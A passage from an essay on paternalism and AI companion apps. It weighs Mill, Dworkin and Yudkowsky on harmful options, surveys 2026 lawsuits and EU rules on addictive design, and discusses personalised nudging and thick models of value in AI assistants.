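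Timing also matters. In the first year, when the librarian still minded how seldom she saw anyone, all three judges would have agreed. A default or a limit then would have been easier to justify and more likely to work.

People can act on an outside judgement without being paternalistic. The woman in Nussbaum's example accepted her husband's violence and had no standard of her own that condemned it. The police can still stop the husband under Mill's rule, since he is harming somebody else. They would be paternalistic if they forced her to leave him for her own good.

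### Offers that people can't handle

The company may already have wronged the librarian by offering her the companion. Like Gerald Dworkin, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Harmful Options*, doubts that an unwanted option is always harmless. He thinks this holds only for highly idealised reasoners. He imagines a computer game with a side corridor that is always visible, bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal. The game would be less fun even for a player who never took the corridor.

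The librarian's friends face a similar situation. Whenever one of them feels hurt, she can turn to an easier companion on her phone, and patience with a difficult friend may start to seem like an odd personal preference.

Yudkowsky then considers a provider that understands people far better than they understand themselves. He asks whether it is kind to offer someone a choice when the provider knows they will choose wrongly. He doesn't think it should remove every choice, since that wouldn't help people either.

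A companion essay from the same day deals with more dangerous offers. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, a single failure of resolve in a world with such offers could mean permanent addiction or a botched change to one's own brain. Staying safe would require constant willpower, which isn't a pleasant way to live.

Yudkowsky suggests that the more dangerous an option is, the more of the work people should have to do themselves. Someone who wanted to stimulate the pleasure centres of his brain might first have to learn neuroscience, and by then he might understand why it was a bad idea. He also distinguishes between letting people use powers they have developed and giving them powers they haven't, with selling such powers somewhere in between. The librarian took two minutes to install a companion she could never have built herself.

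Withholding an option is also a way of controlling people. One reader of *Harmful Options* asked whom people should trust to remove their choices. One reply was that adults are very rarely justified in removing choices from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them.

A provider that keeps companions from the librarian has judged that she can't cope with one, and she is entitled to ask why. Yudkowsky compares a missing option to gravity, which people don't consider tyrannical even though it prevents them from floating off into space. The provider's decision is different because it involves a judgment about how someone should live.

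How much control a provider has over a user depends on whether the user can go elsewhere. A bookshop that won't stock astrology books doesn't control what people read, because they can go to other bookshops. If one company ran the only capable assistant, the assistant's refusals would work like laws, except that users couldn't vote the company out.

Whether others may step in also depends on what the provider knows about the particular user. A barman should refuse another whisky to a man who can't stand up, but the fact that one customer in ten drinks heavily is no reason to close the bar. A provider most clearly wrongs a user when it can see that she is in trouble and keeps pressing the offer on her.

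### What different measures cost

The table applies six kinds of measure to companion apps.

| Measure | Example | What a user who disagrees can do | Effect on a user who no longer minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A yearly summary of her evenings | Ignore it | May show her the whole change at once |
| Optional limits | A nightly cap that she sets | Never set one | None, since she won't set one |
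| Defaults and friction | The app closes at eleven unless she reopens it | Reopen it | Gives her a regular moment to reconsider |
| Design rules | No guilt appeals when she says goodnight | Little, though few people would want them back | Makes leaving easier but gives her no reason to leave |
| Age limits | No companions for under-16s | Wait | None for an adult, though they may protect a value while it forms |
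| Bans | No companions for anyone | Break the law | Removes the companion but doesn't bring back her friends |

Measures further down the table generally restrict autonomy more, but not evenly. A rule against guilt appeals is compulsory for the company but barely restricts the user. A default is optional, yet it can steer thousands of people who never notice it. Even information can intrude on autonomy, since a librarian who likes her life may find an annual warning about it insulting.

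Optional limits respect people's present wishes best, and they helped the phone users in the experiment, most of whom wanted to use their phones less. But they don't help people who no longer want to cut down. Measures such as friction and bans could reach those people, but they also restrict everyone who has thought the matter through and is content.

The librarian's own good isn't enough to justify a ban. A collective trap can justify one on non-paternalistic grounds, because a rule that gets everyone out together may give users something they want but can't get alone. This applies only where most users want to get out.

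### Courts and regulators in 2026

American courts have mostly heard from users who complain on their own behalf. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a young woman said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her at an early age, and that the addiction led to depression and anxiety. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America reports that ten jurors supported her on every question and two opposed her. Meta has to pay $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, $1.8 million, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*.

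In June the judge refused the companies' request for a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* explains that a federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The judge held that the law doesn't cover the platforms' own design choices, and she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Both companies have appealed, so the verdict isn't final.

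This is close to Mill's puzzle about the gambling house. The jury found only that two companies had been careless in how they built and sold their products, and didn't decide how much time anyone should spend on Instagram. The librarian could hardly bring such a case, because she doesn't believe that anything bad has happened to her.

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and many defendants are settling. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant. In August Meta also settled with nearly every American state for up to $18 billion over ten years and agreed to limit how teenagers use its apps. According to The Standard, $5 billion of that payment depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. That condition makes sense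 if teenagers would otherwise move to an app without limits.

European regulators can act without a user complaint. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram in July.

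In November it added a finding about TikTok's recommendations, which it thinks can lead users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok rejects this too and could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. None of these findings is final.

The European Commission doesn't think optional tools are enough. According to Spider's Web's *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie* (2026), its reasons are that users can easily dismiss the time limits and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission suggests that TikTok could turn off infinite scroll after a certain time and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

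Yet the Commission's newest proposal, a draft Digital Fairness Act published on 11 November 2026, would rely on users to switch addictive features off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes a Dutch member of the European Parliament who calls this a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats in the Parliament want the features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the draft leaves too much of the work to users.

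One advantage of a switch over a nightly time limit is that a user can turn off infinite scroll once, on a calm morning, instead of having to resist it every night. But she has to find the switch and still want to use it. The Social Democrats' version gives her the same options but keeps the feature off by default, which protects people who never think about it. Since either on or off has to be the default, off seems the better choice for features that many users regret. The draft isn't law, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither the Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on it.

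Age limits are easier to defend on Mill's terms, because he never applied his rule to children. Dworkin's appeal to later consent also works better for children. A girl of 12 has few settled values for a limit to override, and at 20 she can look back on it with some independence. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Eunews (2026) reports that the European Commission was preparing a proposal for a social media ban in September, and later that month the Commission proposed a Kids Act with separate rules for minors.

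These limits still have drawbacks. Adults may have to prove their age, and a lonely teenager may lose the only people who share his interests. A limit also ends on a birthday, and the young person then starts using the same app without any practice. One Belgian member of the European Parliament asked why the safer design proposed for children shouldn't be the norm for adults too. There is no good reason to exclude adults from rules against tricks, but Mill's objection applies in full to limits on how long an adult may use something.

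### Help from the technology itself

Sunstein has suggested that AI could give each person the nudge that suits her, so that planners would no longer have to treat everyone alike. The app might close at eleven for users who regret their late nights and stay open for everyone else.

Koralus thinks personalising nudges would make nudging worse. When everybody sees the same warning label, people can discuss it and campaign against it. If each person gets a different nudge that nobody else sees, the public can't easily hold the nudgers to account. A general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would help about as little as cookie banners do. Personalised nudging therefore conflicts with Sunstein's own demand for transparency.

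He also asks who would control such a system. Hardly anyone would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. Some central authority would therefore have to impose personalised versions of many existing nudges, and people would have a strong incentive to manipulate its criteria.

Koralus worries most about judgement, because people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant that filters out options it rates as poor also removes chances to learn from them, and it may gradually shape the standards by which people judge it. He calls the result "autocomplete for life". He offers no experiment showing that this happens, and he accepts that people may need help with a growing number of complicated choices. He would build assistants that ask good questions and leave the answers to the user.

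An assistant can also steer people by asking questions. If it asks the librarian when she last saw a friend, it implies that she should have seen one. But she can notice the implication and reject it, which is harder to do when the assistant leaves out an option.

Edelman, Koralus and colleagues want AI systems to look after people's values more directly. They argue that current systems mostly record preferences, and a preference for scrolling looks the same whether it comes from interest, addiction or social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why someone cares about something and how it fits with the rest of their life. For example, an assistant asked about health might establish that the user means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

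Such a model is supposed to distinguish value changes that the person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by manipulation or outside pressure. This would make it more informative than a cap on how far a system may move people's preferences, which restricts good and bad changes alike. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

They say it needn't impose any single vision of a good life, and compare it to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. But a grammar still excludes some strings of words. They want to separate things "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and community, from tastes, fads and addictions. Most people might classify the librarian's attachment to her companion as an addiction, while she calls it love. A system that protects meaningful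 choices has to favour one of these judgments, so their objection to corrected preferences, that somebody must supply the standard from outside, applies here too.

They could reply that every system favours some values. A system that maximises time spent in an app treats the librarian's attachment as a success, and a stated standard is at least easier to dispute than a hidden one. The reply is fair provided users can read the assistant's model of their values, correct it and take it to another provider. The company that sells the companion would be a bad choice to run the assistant.

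The right to correct the model lets the librarian delete friendship from it, which brings back the problem of the changed standard. But three years earlier, she could have told the assistant to ask her about it if she went a month without seeing anyone, and to make her wait a week before she could cancel the instruction. The assistant would then be carrying out her own request, and its designers wouldn't have to decide whether friendship matters. She could still cancel at the end of the week, and the arrangement wouldn't help someone who never thought to ask for it.
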